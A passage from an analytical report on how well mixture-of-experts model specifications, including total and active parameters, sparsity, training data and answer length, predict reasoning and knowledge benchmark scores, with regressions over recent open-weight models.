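Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, ran a more direct test. They trained MoE models at three widths, with 8 to 256 experts per layer, of which 2 to 16 ran for each token. Every model trained on the same 125 billion tokens, about a quarter of them mathematics. They measured memory with TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short text. They measured reasoning with GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and GSM-Plus, a harder variant.

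Adding experts steadily lowered training loss and raised scores on TriviaQA and HellaSwag, but GSM8K scores rose at first and then fell. Models with more active parameters reached a lower loss before their GSM8K scores began to fall, and their best scores were higher. Among models with the same training loss, those that ran more experts per token did better on maths. In this study, the number of active parameters helped predict reasoning performance even when training loss was known.

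The best sparsity also changed with the number of active parameters. Leaving more experts idle improved maths scores in models with few active parameters, but denser designs did better in models with many. Nakamura and colleagues explain this partly by the fact that each expert learns only from the tokens it receives. With 2 of 8 experts running, each expert trains on about 31 billion of the 125 billion tokens, but with 2 of 256 it trains on about 1 billion (calculated, assuming an even load). Maths accuracy peaked at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or about 6 billion total parameters for 125 billion tokens (calculated).

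This seems to contradict the finding by Jelassi and colleagues that MoE and dense models reason equally well at equal loss. A difference in training data per parameter may explain the conflict. Jelassi and colleagues' largest model had about 15 tokens per total parameter, close to the peak that Nakamura and colleagues found, while Nakamura and colleagues' sparsest wide models had only 2 or 3 (both calculated from the published dimensions). Jelassi and colleagues may never have reached the range where extra experts do harm.

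The groups also disagree about which tests measure reasoning. Jelassi and colleagues classify both HellaSwag and ARC, a set of school science questions, as reasoning tests. Nakamura and colleagues classify HellaSwag as a memory test, and Abnar and colleagues classify ARC as a test of world knowledge. The most consistent evidence that reasoning differs from knowledge therefore comes from maths and programming.

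### Whether more data or more training removes the decline

Nakamura and colleagues tried to remove the decline. They had each model answer every GSM8K problem 128 times and took the most common answer. They also trained the models further with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers. Both methods raised scores, but accuracy still rose and then fell as the number of experts increased.

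Another experiment increased the number of experts per token in a model already trained with two. Using four sometimes helped with single answers, but two worked best over 128 answers. This suggests that more compute per token helps reliably only if the model was trained with it.

Their data included GSM8K's own training problems and synthetic problems derived from them. When they removed these, the pattern stayed the same for models without reinforcement learning but changed somewhat for models with it. They left explaining this to future work. The claim that reinforcement learning doesn't change the best sparsity is therefore less secure than their results for models without it.

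The amount of training data might matter more. One design, with 2 of 16 experts active, was trained on a trillion tokens to check the choice of 125 billion.

| Training tokens | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | GSM8K | GSM-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 billion | 27.9% | 42.6% | 31.8% | 18.8% |
| 1 trillion | 53.5% | 53.8% | 36.3% | 21.4% |

Nakamura and colleagues say that reasoning needs a lot of data and memory needs a lot of parameters. In this table, however, eight times as much data nearly doubled the TriviaQA score but barely improved the maths scores. They attribute this to the larger dataset being mostly general web text. If they are right, tokens per parameter is a poor measure unless it counts only relevant tokens. The check covers only one design, so it can't show whether the best sparsity changes with more data, though they expect that it might move towards sparser models.

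Relevant text is limited, so developers often train on it several times. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that this hurts MoE models more than dense ones. They trained models with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters on a fixed number of tokens and varied how many were unique. Small dense models tolerated about eight repetitions with little damage, while MoE models of the same active size got noticeably worse after four. At 32 repetitions, the dense models had lower loss than the MoE models.

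The damage from repeated training text tracked a model's total parameter count. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as MoE models with 158 and 244 million total parameters, although the MoE models had only 80 million active parameters. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, reduced the damage, but no method matched training on unique text.

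Repeating training data may explain part of the decline that Nakamura and colleagues saw in programming, where adding experts also lowered scores beyond a certain point. They trained those models on the same Python code four times, the number of repetitions at which Jha and colleagues began to see damage. Jha and colleagues mainly measured loss, not reasoning, so this explanation is plausible but untested. If it is correct, that part of the decline comes from a shortage of suitable text, and a developer with enough text could avoid it.

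### Compute per answer

Compute per token leaves out how many tokens a model writes before it answers. Leaving aside the attention to earlier tokens, an answer takes

compute per answer ≈ 2 × N_a × T

where T is the number of tokens written, which depends on post-training and on the setting that the user chooses.

Abnar and colleagues directly measured how answer length affects accuracy. They asked models from Alibaba's Qwen1.5 family to solve GSM8K problems after seeing ten worked examples, which another model had rewritten at different lengths. Longer examples led to longer answers, with a correlation of 0.88. As the average answer grew from about one word to about 70, the accuracy of the dense model with 14 billion parameters rose from 20% to 70%, while that of the model with 0.5 billion parameters rose only from 1% to 5%. In this experiment, longer answers did not make up for the smaller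 model's size, and the larger model's lead grew from 19 to 65 percentage points.

The one MoE model tested gained more accuracy per additional word than dense models with the same number of active parameters would. One model is little evidence, and its advantage could come from having more total parameters than those dense models. Still, the result goes against the idea that sparse models are especially weak at reasoning.

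*Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (Prucs, Csutora and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 open models, including models trained to reason at length, using the same prompts and procedure. The table shows some of the results. AIME 2025 is a US secondary-school mathematics competition with 30 problems. gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI with three levels of reasoning effort, and Qwen3-30B-A3B are MoE models, while Qwen3-4B is dense.

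| Model | Setting or version | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | Low | 43.3% | 55.0% | 92.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medium | 56.6% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | High | 80.0% | 70.7% | 92.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Instruct | 53.3% | 63.1% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Thinking | 83.3% | 71.7% | 95.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Instruct | 50.0% | 52.0% | 92.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | Thinking | 76.7% | 63.1% | 94.5% |

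The three gpt-oss-20b rows use the same weights, but the AIME score nearly doubles between the lowest and highest reasoning-effort settings. The setting makes no real difference on GSM8K, which is too easy to separate these models. The two versions of each Qwen3 model share an architecture but differ in post-training, and the thinking versions score 27 to 30 points higher on AIME. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 also share an architecture and differ in post-training.

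Prucs and colleagues don't list how many tokens gpt-oss-20b wrote at each setting, but the compute for an answer of a given length can be calculated from their formula and the dimensions they publish. The model uses about 7 billion FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 7 × 10^12 FLOP, ignoring the prompt. An answer of 20,000 tokens takes about 1.9 × 10^14 FLOP, which is about 27 times as much rather than 20, because each new token also attends to all the earlier ones. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 11 times as much compute per token as gpt-oss-20b, so the length of an answer can change the compute per answer more than the choice between a small and a large model.

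Gemma 3 27B, a dense model without this kind of reasoning training, scored 26.7% on AIME in the same tests, while Qwen3-4B Thinking scored 76.7% with about a seventh of the parameters. In the experiment by Abnar and colleagues, by contrast, longer answers hardly helped the smallest model. The most likely reason for the difference is that Qwen3-4B Thinking had learned during post-training how to use a long answer.

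Prucs and colleagues found that accuracy levels off as models generate more tokens, sooner on easy tests than on hard ones, and that 97% of the models used more compute on wrong answers than on right ones. A long answer is often a sign that the problem is too hard for the model, so average answer length is also hard to interpret in a forecast.

The Qwen3 pairs also test active size directly. Qwen3-30B-A3B has slightly fewer active parameters than Qwen3-4B but more than seven times as many in total, and its thinking version scored higher on GPQA and on two maths competitions, AIME and HMMT. The MoE model solved 47 of the 60 maths problems and the dense model solved 40, a gap that could be chance. GPQA also tests scientific knowledge, where having more total parameters helps. Still, the scores are not evidence that a model with few active parameters reasons only as well as a dense model with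 the same number.

Prucs and colleagues conclude that MoE models get the highest accuracy for a given amount of compute per answer. Their sample includes only two MoE architectures, both recent models trained to reason, so age and post-training may explain part of the advantage. They may also have overestimated the compute of one of the two, Qwen3-30B-A3B, because the dimensions they list for it would give about 15 billion active parameters under their formula instead of 3 billion (calculated). If they used those dimensions, the MoE advantage is larger than they report.

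### From small models to current reasoning models

The largest model that Nakamura and colleagues trained had about 7 billion active parameters and used about 5 × 10^21 FLOP in training (calculated). DeepSeek V4-Pro used roughly 1,800 times as much. The model they trained on a trillion tokens solved 36% of the GSM8K problems, whereas every gpt-oss and Qwen3 model in the table above solves more than 90%. The controlled experiments were therefore run on models that fail most grade-school problems, and nobody has shown that the same limits apply to models that solve competition problems.

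The experiment's reinforcement learning was also brief, with 105 steps and answers of at most 1,024 tokens. Current reasoning models learn to write much longer answers, which add compute without adding active parameters. Training for longer answers may therefore offset a small active size in ways the experiment couldn't detect.

If the peak at 20 training tokens per total parameter holds at larger scale, the biggest open models are not too sparse. DeepSeek-V3, at 22, is near the peak, and so is V4-Pro, at about 20 (calculated from DeepSeek's figures), although both use only a small fraction of their experts for each token. The match may be a coincidence, because the peak comes from a single dataset with an unusually high proportion of maths.

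Developers are adding inactive parameters much faster than active ones. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reports that total size grew by a factor of 2.4 from DeepSeek-V3 to V4-Pro, while active size grew by a factor of 1.3. From Qwen3-235B to Qwen3.5-397B, total size grew by a factor of 1.7 while active size fell from 22 to 17 billion parameters. Developers have cost reasons for this, so their choice doesn't prove that reasoning keeps improving with total size. But a forecaster who used only active size would predict no progress in reasoning between those two Qwen models.

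The finding that extra experts help knowledge more than reasoning is the most likely to carry over, because it appeared in synthetic tasks, maths and programming. The number of experts beyond which adding more starts to hurt is much less certain, since it depends on how much suitable text each developer has. Forecasters should therefore expect total size to improve reasoning scores less than knowledge scores, and should compare models only at similar reasoning settings.

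## How well do specifications predict benchmark scores across released models?

Controlled experiments change one property of a model and keep the rest fixed, but released models differ in several ways at once, including size, training text, post-training, age, and how long they reason before answering. Forecasters still have to learn from released models, because any model they want to forecast will differ from its competitors in all these ways.

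### Factual accuracy follows total size

The relation between size and score is clearest on factual questions, as it was in Li's test of obscure facts. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from Artificial Analysis with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health, business and software. Models answer without tools and are instructed to answer only if they are confident. Accuracy is the share of all 6,000 questions that a model gets right, so declining a question counts the same as getting it wrong.

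Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of Artificial Analysis, says in the Latent Space podcast interview *Artificial Analysis* (2026) that accuracy on AA-Omniscience tracks total parameters more closely than anything else the company measures. The company's *AA-Omniscience* page plots the two against each other for open-weight models.

The benchmark's headline score, the Omniscience Index, is less suitable for this purpose. It subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so it favours models that abstain rather than guess, as Li's original scoring did. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the April scores of the three leading open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, by far the largest, scored −10, against +4 for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro and +6 for Kimi K2.6. Abstaining affects plain accuracy too, though less. One model in the original paper attempted only 42% of the questions,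 so its accuracy could not have exceeded 42%.

Nine Realm Labs fitted scores on five benchmarks against total parameters. R² was 0.84 for factual accuracy and 0.75 for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test of academic subjects, but only 0.07 for the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Adding the share of active parameters did not improve the fits.

These figures are easier to interpret as errors. A fitted line's typical error is roughly √(1 − R²) times the error from ignoring size and always guessing the average score. That factor is 0.40 for factual accuracy, 0.50 for MMLU-Pro and 0.96 for the index (calculated). Knowing a model's total size therefore removes more than half of the error in forecasting factual accuracy, but almost none in forecasting the index.

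Li is not alone in estimating size from scores. R-bloggers' *How many parameters does GPT-5 have?* (2025), for example, predicts the logarithm of a model's parameter count from its benchmark results, its family and whether it is a reasoning model. With a single score and a single measure of size, R² is the same both ways:

R² = S_xy² / (S_xx × S_yy)

S_xx is the sum, over all models, of the squared difference between each model's x and the average x. S_yy is the same sum for y, and S_xy is the sum of the products of the two differences. Swapping x and y leaves the formula unchanged, so an R² of 0.84 between size and factual accuracy applies equally to estimating a closed model's size from its score and to forecasting an open model's score from its size. The errors are in different units, a factor of size for the first and points for the second.

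### Twelve models on one index

Most forecasters want to predict a general index, and the data needed to test how well specifications do this are public. Raschka's *A curated reference for modern language-model architectures* lists sizes, release dates and Intelligence Index scores for over a hundred models. This report uses the copy from 17 October 2026, when the index was in its 4.3 series.

Mixing index versions would ruin the fit, since Kimi K2.6 scored 54 in April but 27.0 in the October snapshot. By November, Artificial Analysis was ranking large open models by another measure, the Progress Index, on its page *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*.

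The table includes each developer's largest MoE model released by 30 June 2026, or the earlier one where two are the same size. It leaves out models missing a score in any of the index's four categories (general, scientific, coding and agents). Raschka (2026) explains that the gallery copies an estimated total when Artificial Analysis hasn't finished testing a model, so a missing category score probably means the total is an estimate. This rule excludes some well-known models, including Qwen3-235B and MiMo-V2-Flash.

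| Model | Developer | Released | Total | Active | Active share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1,600B | 49B | 3.1% | 36.0 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | April 2026 | 1,020B | 42B | 4.1% | 26.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | April 2026 | 1,000B | 32B | 3.2% | 27.0 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai | April 2026 | 744B | 40B | 5.4% | 26.1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI | December 2025 | 673B | 41B | 6.1% | 9.3 |
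| Nemotron 3 Ultra | NVIDIA | June 2026 | 550B | 55B | 10% | 22.9 |
| MiniMax M3 | MiniMax | June 2026 | 428B | 23B | 5.4% | 29.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | April 2025 | 400B | 17B | 4.3% | 9.3 |
| Trinity Large | Arcee AI | January 2026 | 400B | 13B | 3.3% | 10.8 |
| Command A+ | Cohere | May 2026 | 218B | 25B | 11.5% | 13.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | August 2025 | 117B | 5.1B | 4.4% | 11.6 |
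| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba | April 2026 | 35B | 3B | 8.6% | 18.2 |

Larger models generally score higher, but there are big exceptions. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores twice as high as Mistral Large 3 with about a twentieth of the total parameters.

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of a model's size in billions of parameters and y its score. The least-squares line has slope S_xy / S_xx. The table below gives the sums and results for both measures of size, calculated from the twelve models.

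| | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| S_xy | 22.97 | 18.22 |
| S_xx | 2.300 | 1.745 |
| S_yy | 906.3 | 906.3 |
| Slope | 22.97 / 2.300 = 10.0 | 18.22 / 1.745 = 10.4 |
| Fitted line | −6.2 + 10.0 log₁₀ N | 6.0 + 10.4 log₁₀ N_a |
| R² | 22.97² / (2.300 × 906.3) = 0.25 | 18.22² / (1.745 × 906.3) = 0.21 |
| Typical error | 8.2 points | 8.5 points |

Kimi K2.6 has 1,000 billion parameters, so its x is 3 and the first line, for total size, predicts −6.2 + 30.0 = 23.8, close to its actual score of 27.0. The line predicts 22.0 for Mistral Large 3, more than twice the actual 9.3, and 9.2 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, about half the actual 18.2. Guessing the average score, 20.0, for every model gives a typical error of 9.1 points, and the line reduces that error by only about a tenth. Using the same data to estimate a model's total size from its score would give a typical error of about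 a factor of 2.6.

Measurement noise is too small to explain these misses. In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith says the index's margin of error is about one point either way.

Part of the explanation is that developers seem to have trained to very different degrees for the skills the index covers. In the agents category, which tests multi-step tasks with tools, five of the twelve models scored below 2 out of 100, including Mistral Large 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 12.7. Scores in the other categories don't follow size much better. R² with total parameters is 0.14 for the general category, 0.23 for science, 0.24 for agents and 0.45 for coding (calculated).

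### How stable the two fits are

With only twelve models, a single one can change the result, and DeepSeek V4-Pro is the most doubtful entry. In April it scored 52, two points behind both Kimi K2.6 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, but in the October snapshot it leads them by about ten. DeepSeek has updated its V4 models since April. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the July update of the smaller V4-Flash scored 50 on the version of the index used at the time, up from 40 for the April version. The gallery therefore probably lists a later V4-Pro's score under the April release date.

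Without V4-Pro, R² falls to 0.13 for total parameters and 0.14 for active parameters, which reverses their order. Removing Qwen3.6-35B-A3B instead raises R² to 0.47 and 0.32, respectively. A forecaster could therefore report a weak or a moderate relationship depending on a defensible decision about one model. Given this sensitivity, the gap between the 0.07 that Nine Realm Labs found for the index and the 0.25 found here isn't surprising.

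Prediction errors are larger on held-out models than on the models used to fit the line. When each of the twelve models is left out in turn and its score is predicted from a line fitted to the other eleven, the typical error is 10.2 points with total parameters and 9.5 with active parameters. Predicting the average score of the other eleven, which ignores size, also gives a typical error of 9.5 points (all calculated), so neither parameter count forecasts the index better than that average on this sample.

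A larger sample doesn't help much. The gallery has 23 MoE models released by the end of June 2026 with scores in all four categories, including several from the same developers. Fits to all of them give an R² of 0.25 for total parameters and 0.19 for active parameters (calculated).

Total parameters predict scores slightly better than active parameters in most of these fits, but the two measures are hard to separate with these twelve models. Developers who build larger models usually raise both counts, and in this sample the logarithm of one accounts for 82% of the variation in the logarithm of the other. Adding active parameters to the fit for total parameters leaves R² at 0.25. Adding the active share would make no difference either, because its logarithm is the difference between the other two, and this agrees with the result from Nine Realm Labs. Compute per token may still matter to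 capability, but twelve models whose total and active sizes rise together would be unlikely to reveal a separate effect.

### Matched pairs

Comparing models that match in one size but differ in the other avoids this problem. The pairs below come from the same snapshot, and the models in each pair came out within about two months of each other. Qwen3.6-27B is a dense model.

| Similar in | Models | Total | Active | Score |
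|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Nemotron 3 Super / Mistral Small 4 | 120B / 119B | 12B / 6.6B | 12.8 / 11.3 |
| Total | Command A+ / MiniMax M2.7 | 218B / 230B | 25B / 10B | 13.1 / 22.8 |
| Total | Qwen3.6-27B / Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 27B / 35B | 27B / 3B | 21.4 / 18.2 |
| Active | MiniMax M2.7 / Nemotron 3 Super | 230B / 120B | 10B / 12B | 22.8 / 12.8 |
| Active | MiniMax M3 / Command A+ | 428B / 218B | 23B / 25B | 29.2 / 13.1 |
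| Active | MiMo-V2.5-Pro / GLM-5.1 | 1,020B / 744B | 42B / 40B | 26.0 / 26.1 |
| Both | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B / North Mini Code | 35B / 30B | 3B / 3B | 18.2 / 9.9 |

At first sight, total size seems to predict scores better than active size does. In the three pairs with similar total size, the model with more active parameters scores 1.5 points higher, 9.7 points lower and 3.2 points higher. In the three pairs with similar active size, the model with the larger total size scores 10.0 and 16.1 points higher when it is about twice as large, and the same when it is 1.4 times as large.

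The last row undermines that reading, because Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Cohere's North Mini Code have nearly the same total and active sizes yet differ by 8.3 points. A gap that large can come from the developer alone, or from the model's purpose, since Cohere built North Mini Code for programming. The three largest gaps in the other rows all involve a MiniMax model, and two of them compare MiniMax with Cohere. These gaps may mainly reflect that MiniMax got better performance from its models than Cohere did.

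The two Qwen models are the fairest comparison, because Alibaba released them a week apart and they belong to the same generation. The dense model uses nine times as many parameters per token and scores higher in all four categories. In the previous generation, the 35B MoE model scored about 3 points higher than the dense 27B model on Li's test of obscure facts. We would expect both results if factual knowledge increases with total size and other skills benefit from compute per token. However, the newer models are a single pair, and the dense one leads by only 3.2 points, whereas the fitted line for active parameters would predict about 10 from a ninefold increase.

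Other developers have released a smaller and a larger MoE model on the same day, which keeps age and most of the recipe constant.

| Smaller and larger model | Ratio of total sizes | Ratio of active sizes | Difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b | 5.6× | 1.4× | +2.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 3.3× | 2.8× | +4.2 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash and V4-Pro (April versions) | 5.6× | 3.8× | +4 |

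The ratios are calculated from the published sizes. The scores in the first two rows come from the October snapshot. The DeepSeek scores, 40 and 44, come from *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* and are based on an earlier version of the index, so the 4-point difference between them is not directly comparable with the differences in the other rows.

The larger model has several times as many parameters and scores higher in all three cases, but only by 3 to 4 points. That gain is smaller than the difference between Alibaba's and Cohere's models of the same size. Someone who has a score for a developer's small model can therefore predict with some confidence that the large one will do a little better, but the specification of a model from an unfamiliar developer supports a much weaker prediction.

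### Twelve developers are not twelve independent tests

The models in the table are much less independent than a regression assumes, because their developers borrow from one another and fall into groups.

Six of the twelve models come from developers based in China (DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba). Their average score is 27.1, while the other six average 12.8. Whether the developer is based in China accounts for 67% of the variation in scores, compared with 25% for total size (calculated). Artificial Analysis also reported in April that Chinese laboratories had made all ten of the highest-scoring open-weight models.

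That 67% is a poor basis for forecasting because the pattern was found and tested in the same data. All six Chinese models came out between April and June 2026, while only two of the others did, so the grouping partly reflects age. Still, it shows that a factor missing from the specification can easily outweigh those included in it. If developers in one group happened to prefer large models, a regression would attribute to size the effects of whatever else they did well.

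Many of the designs also descend from DeepSeek-V3. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, by Raschka, describes Mistral Large 3 as nearly a copy of it with larger experts, and Kimi K2, whose architecture K2.6 keeps, as a larger version of the same design. Raschka also writes that Llama 4 Maverick follows DeepSeek's general approach, GLM-5 uses two of DeepSeek's attention methods, and Trinity Large arranges its experts in a similar way. These are five of the table's eleven models from developers other than DeepSeek. More generally, Raschka notes how structurally similar language models have remained since GPT-2.

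Shared recipes narrow the range of designs, which leaves a regression little to learn from. The active share in the table runs only from 3.1% to 11.5%, whereas the experiments on small models covered everything from under 1% to fully dense. The specification also leaves much of the score undetermined, since the five relatives of DeepSeek-V3 have broadly similar designs but their scores range from 9.3 to 27.0.

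Specifications don't record whether a developer trained a model on text written by a stronger model, as DeepSeek did with DeepSeek-V3. This process, called distillation, can give a small model abilities unexpected for its size. If several developers distil from the same strong model, their models' scores will move closer together regardless of size, and a line fitted to scores against size will be flatter than the true effect of size.

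One way to avoid the effects of post-training is to study base models, which have only been pre-trained. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) catalogued 92 open base models released between 2019 and 2024 and trained regression models to predict their benchmark results from scale, architecture and the composition of the training data. With 92 models, the regressions can use more inputs than they could with a dozen. The results are less relevant to forecasters, though, who usually want to know about the finished model.

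### The models nobody released

A developer that trains a disappointing model can decide not to publish it, so the public record leaves out many failures. The direction of the resulting bias depends on how developers decide what to publish.

If developers released only models that scored above some minimum, the line fitted to released models would be too flat. Large models would nearly always pass, but small ones would pass only when they turned out unusually well, so the released small models would score higher on average than small models in general. This selection may partly explain why Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scores twice what the line predicts for its size.

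Developers may instead set a higher standard for releasing a large model, because it costs more to run. A laboratory that trains two sizes and finds that the larger one is no better has little reason to publish it. This selection would make the fitted line too steep. It would also bias the same-day pairs above, because every published pair would show the larger model ahead even if some unpublished pairs did not. The selection isn't complete, at least across generations. Mistral Small 4, from March 2026, scores 11.3, two points above the much larger Mistral Large 3 from three months earlier.

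Selective testing also limits the data. In Raschka's snapshot of 2 November 2026, 87 of the 110 models in the gallery had a matching page at Artificial Analysis, but only 15 had a total score on version 5.0 of the index. A fit to this newest version would therefore use only a small set of models, probably the more popular ones. Older and less successful models, which would show how much size helps without a good training recipe, are the least likely to get a new score.

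In the Latent Space interview, Hill-Smith says that laboratories target whatever gets measured, so scores on a prominent test, such as competition mathematics, can rise without an equal gain in general ability. A developer that concentrates on the tests in an index will score above the line for its size, and one that concentrates on something else, such as a particular language or industry, will score below it. The configuration file does not record what a developer concentrated on. Factual recall is harder to improve this way, which may be one reason total size predicts factual recall so much better than it predicts the index.

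## How much of the link between size and capability is due to release date?

The fits in the previous section did not account for release dates. Developers improve their training data, post-training and reinforcement learning every year, while also building larger models. The slope of a line fitted to size alone therefore includes some of the effect of those improvements.

Comparing models from different years can greatly exaggerate the effect of size. In its April 2026 review of open-weight releases, Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2.6 54 points and DeepSeek V3-0324, the best open model of a year earlier, 22. K2.6 has 1 trillion parameters and V3-0324 has 671 billion, so a line through the two would attribute 32 points to a 49% increase in size. That works out to 185 points per tenfold increase, on a scale that ends at 100. DeepSeek V4-Pro, released in the same week as K2.6, has 1.6 trillion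 parameters and scored 52, two points below K2.6.

The best evidence on the effect of time alone comes from models whose scores rose while their architecture stayed the same. Raschka points out that a difference in score can't be attributed to a particular design choice, because training data, post-training and reasoning settings also differ. When the architecture is the same, only those other factors can explain a higher score.

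### One architecture, six releases

Between December 2024 and December 2025, DeepSeek released several models with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, the sizes of DeepSeek-V3. The table gives their scores on three versions of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Scores can only be compared within a column.

| Model | Released | Reasoning | Spring 2025 | August 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
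|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | No | 46 | | 8 |
| R1 | January 2025 | Yes | 60 | | |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | No | 53 | 44 | 10 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Yes | 68 | 59 | |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | No | | 49 | |
| V3.1 | August 2025 | Yes | | 60 | |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | No | | | 16 |

The spring 2025 scores come from LatestLY's *DeepSeek V3-032* and Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek's R1 leaps over xAI, Meta and Anthropic* (2025). V3's score of 46 is calculated from the 7-point gain reported for V3-0324. *DeepSeek V3.1 Release* gives the August scores. The autumn 2026 scores come from Artificial Analysis' model pages *DeepSeek V3 (Dec '24) Intelligence, Performance & Price Analysis*, *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de DeepSeek V3 0324* and *DeepSeek V3.2 (Non-reasoning)*. None of these pages gives the index version, but all three give a median of 12 for comparable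 models, which suggests they use the same scale. The score for V3.2 is an estimate.

On the spring 2025 index, DeepSeek's large architecture gained 22 points in the five months between the original V3 and R1-0528. On the same day as R1-0528, DeepSeek released an 8-billion-parameter dense model trained on R1-0528's reasoning, which scored 52. The small model was 16 points behind R1-0528, a smaller gap than the large architecture's gain since December, and it scored 6 points higher than the original V3.

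Much of the 22-point gain came from training the model to reason before answering. Gains between models of the same kind were smaller, at 7 points from V3 to V3-0324 and 8 from R1 to R1-0528. Artificial Analysis attributes R1-0528's gain to reinforcement learning on the same pre-trained model. R1-0528 also used 40% more tokens than R1 to complete the index, so part of its gain came from using more compute per answer.

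Progress was uneven. V3.1 scored 5 points higher than V3-0324 without reasoning but only 1 point higher than R1-0528 with reasoning. In autumn 2026, the non-reasoning models still showed an 8-point gain over the year from V3 to V3.2. On the line fitted to total size in the previous section, which uses a similar period of the index, a model about six times larger scores 8 points higher (calculated).

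V3.2 has the same parameter counts as the others but differs in compute per token. *DeepSeek Cuts Inference Costs* describes how V3.2's experimental version, V3.2-Exp, introduced sparse attention, which reduces the compute needed to process long inputs. Models with the same architecture may also differ in pre-training. The Decoder's *Deepseek's first hybrid model V3.1 outperforms its R1 reasoning model on benchmarks* confirms that V3.1 kept the V3 design, but this doesn't establish whether DeepSeek trained it on additional text.

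### Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4-Flash

Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 models, from K2 through K2 Thinking, K2.5 and K2.6, have all had 1 trillion total and 32 billion active parameters. Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models* describes K2 Thinking as a reasoning version of K2 with the same architecture.

On GDPval-AA, which uses Elo ratings to rank models on office work such as preparing presentations, K2.5 was rated 1,309 in January (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.5*, 2026) and K2.6 was rated 1,520 in April (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K2.6*, 2026). By the standard Elo formula, K2.6 would win about 77% of comparisons with K2.5 (calculated). K2.6 also used about 160 million reasoning tokens to complete the index, compared with about 82 million for K2.5, so longer reasoning may explain some of the gain.

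Its factual knowledge barely changed. On AA-Omniscience, the index of right answers minus wrong ones rose from −11 to +6, but almost all of the gain came from declining to answer more often. The benchmark's hallucination rate is the share of the questions a model fails to answer correctly on which it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. The three published figures are related by

index = accuracy − hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

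K2.5 had an accuracy of about 32%, calculated from its index of −11 and hallucination rate of 64%. K2.6 had an accuracy of 33%.

DeepSeek V4-Flash shows the same split more directly. DeepSeek updated the April model in July 2026 but kept its 284 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* calls the update a fine-tune. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested both releases on version 4.1 of its index.

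| Measure | April release | July release |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | 40 | 50 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (Elo) | 1,189 | 1,559 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, tasks on a command line | 62% | 79% |
| CritPt, research-level physics | 8% | 17% |
| GPQA Diamond | 90% | 91% |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 37% | 37% |
| Output tokens to complete the index | 234 million | 206 million |

The largest gains were in tool use. Unlike R1-0528 and K2.6, the new V4-Flash wrote fewer tokens than its predecessor, so longer answers can't explain its 10-point gain.

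Score differences between architectures on the same index version were similarly large. Two weeks earlier, Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion total parameters and, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, an estimated 50 billion active. K3 scored 57, only 7 points above the updated V4-Flash, although it has ten times as many total parameters. It scored 13 points higher than K2.6, which came out three months earlier and is about a third of its size. Size may not explain all 13 points, because V4-Flash gained 10 in the same three months without growing.

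According to Artificial Analysis's July review of K3, the model's factual accuracy did rise, from 33% to 46%, while accuracy stayed the same in the two families that kept their size. Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us*, however, quotes DeepSeek as attributing V3.2's narrower knowledge, compared with the leading closed models, to less total training compute. K3 has more parameters than K2.6 and probably used more training compute, so its gain doesn't show which of the two matters.

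### The densing law

These families show how much a fixed design can gain, mostly through post-training. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, instead measured how quickly base models improve for their size. The researchers work at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest. They define a model's capability density as

density = effective size / actual size

A model's effective size is the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark scores. A 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

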